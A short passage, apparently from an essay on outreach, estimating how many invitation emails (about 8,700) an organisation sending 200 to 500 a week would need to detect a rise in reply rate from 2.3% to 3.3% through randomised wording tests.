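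Even a successful experiment would only cover people who agree to take part, whereas most outreach fails before anyone reads the argument. An organisation could study that problem by randomly varying the wording of its invitations and counting replies. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week. At that pace, detecting a rise in the reply rate from 2.3% with one wording to 3.3% with another would take about 8,700 emails, or four to ten months.
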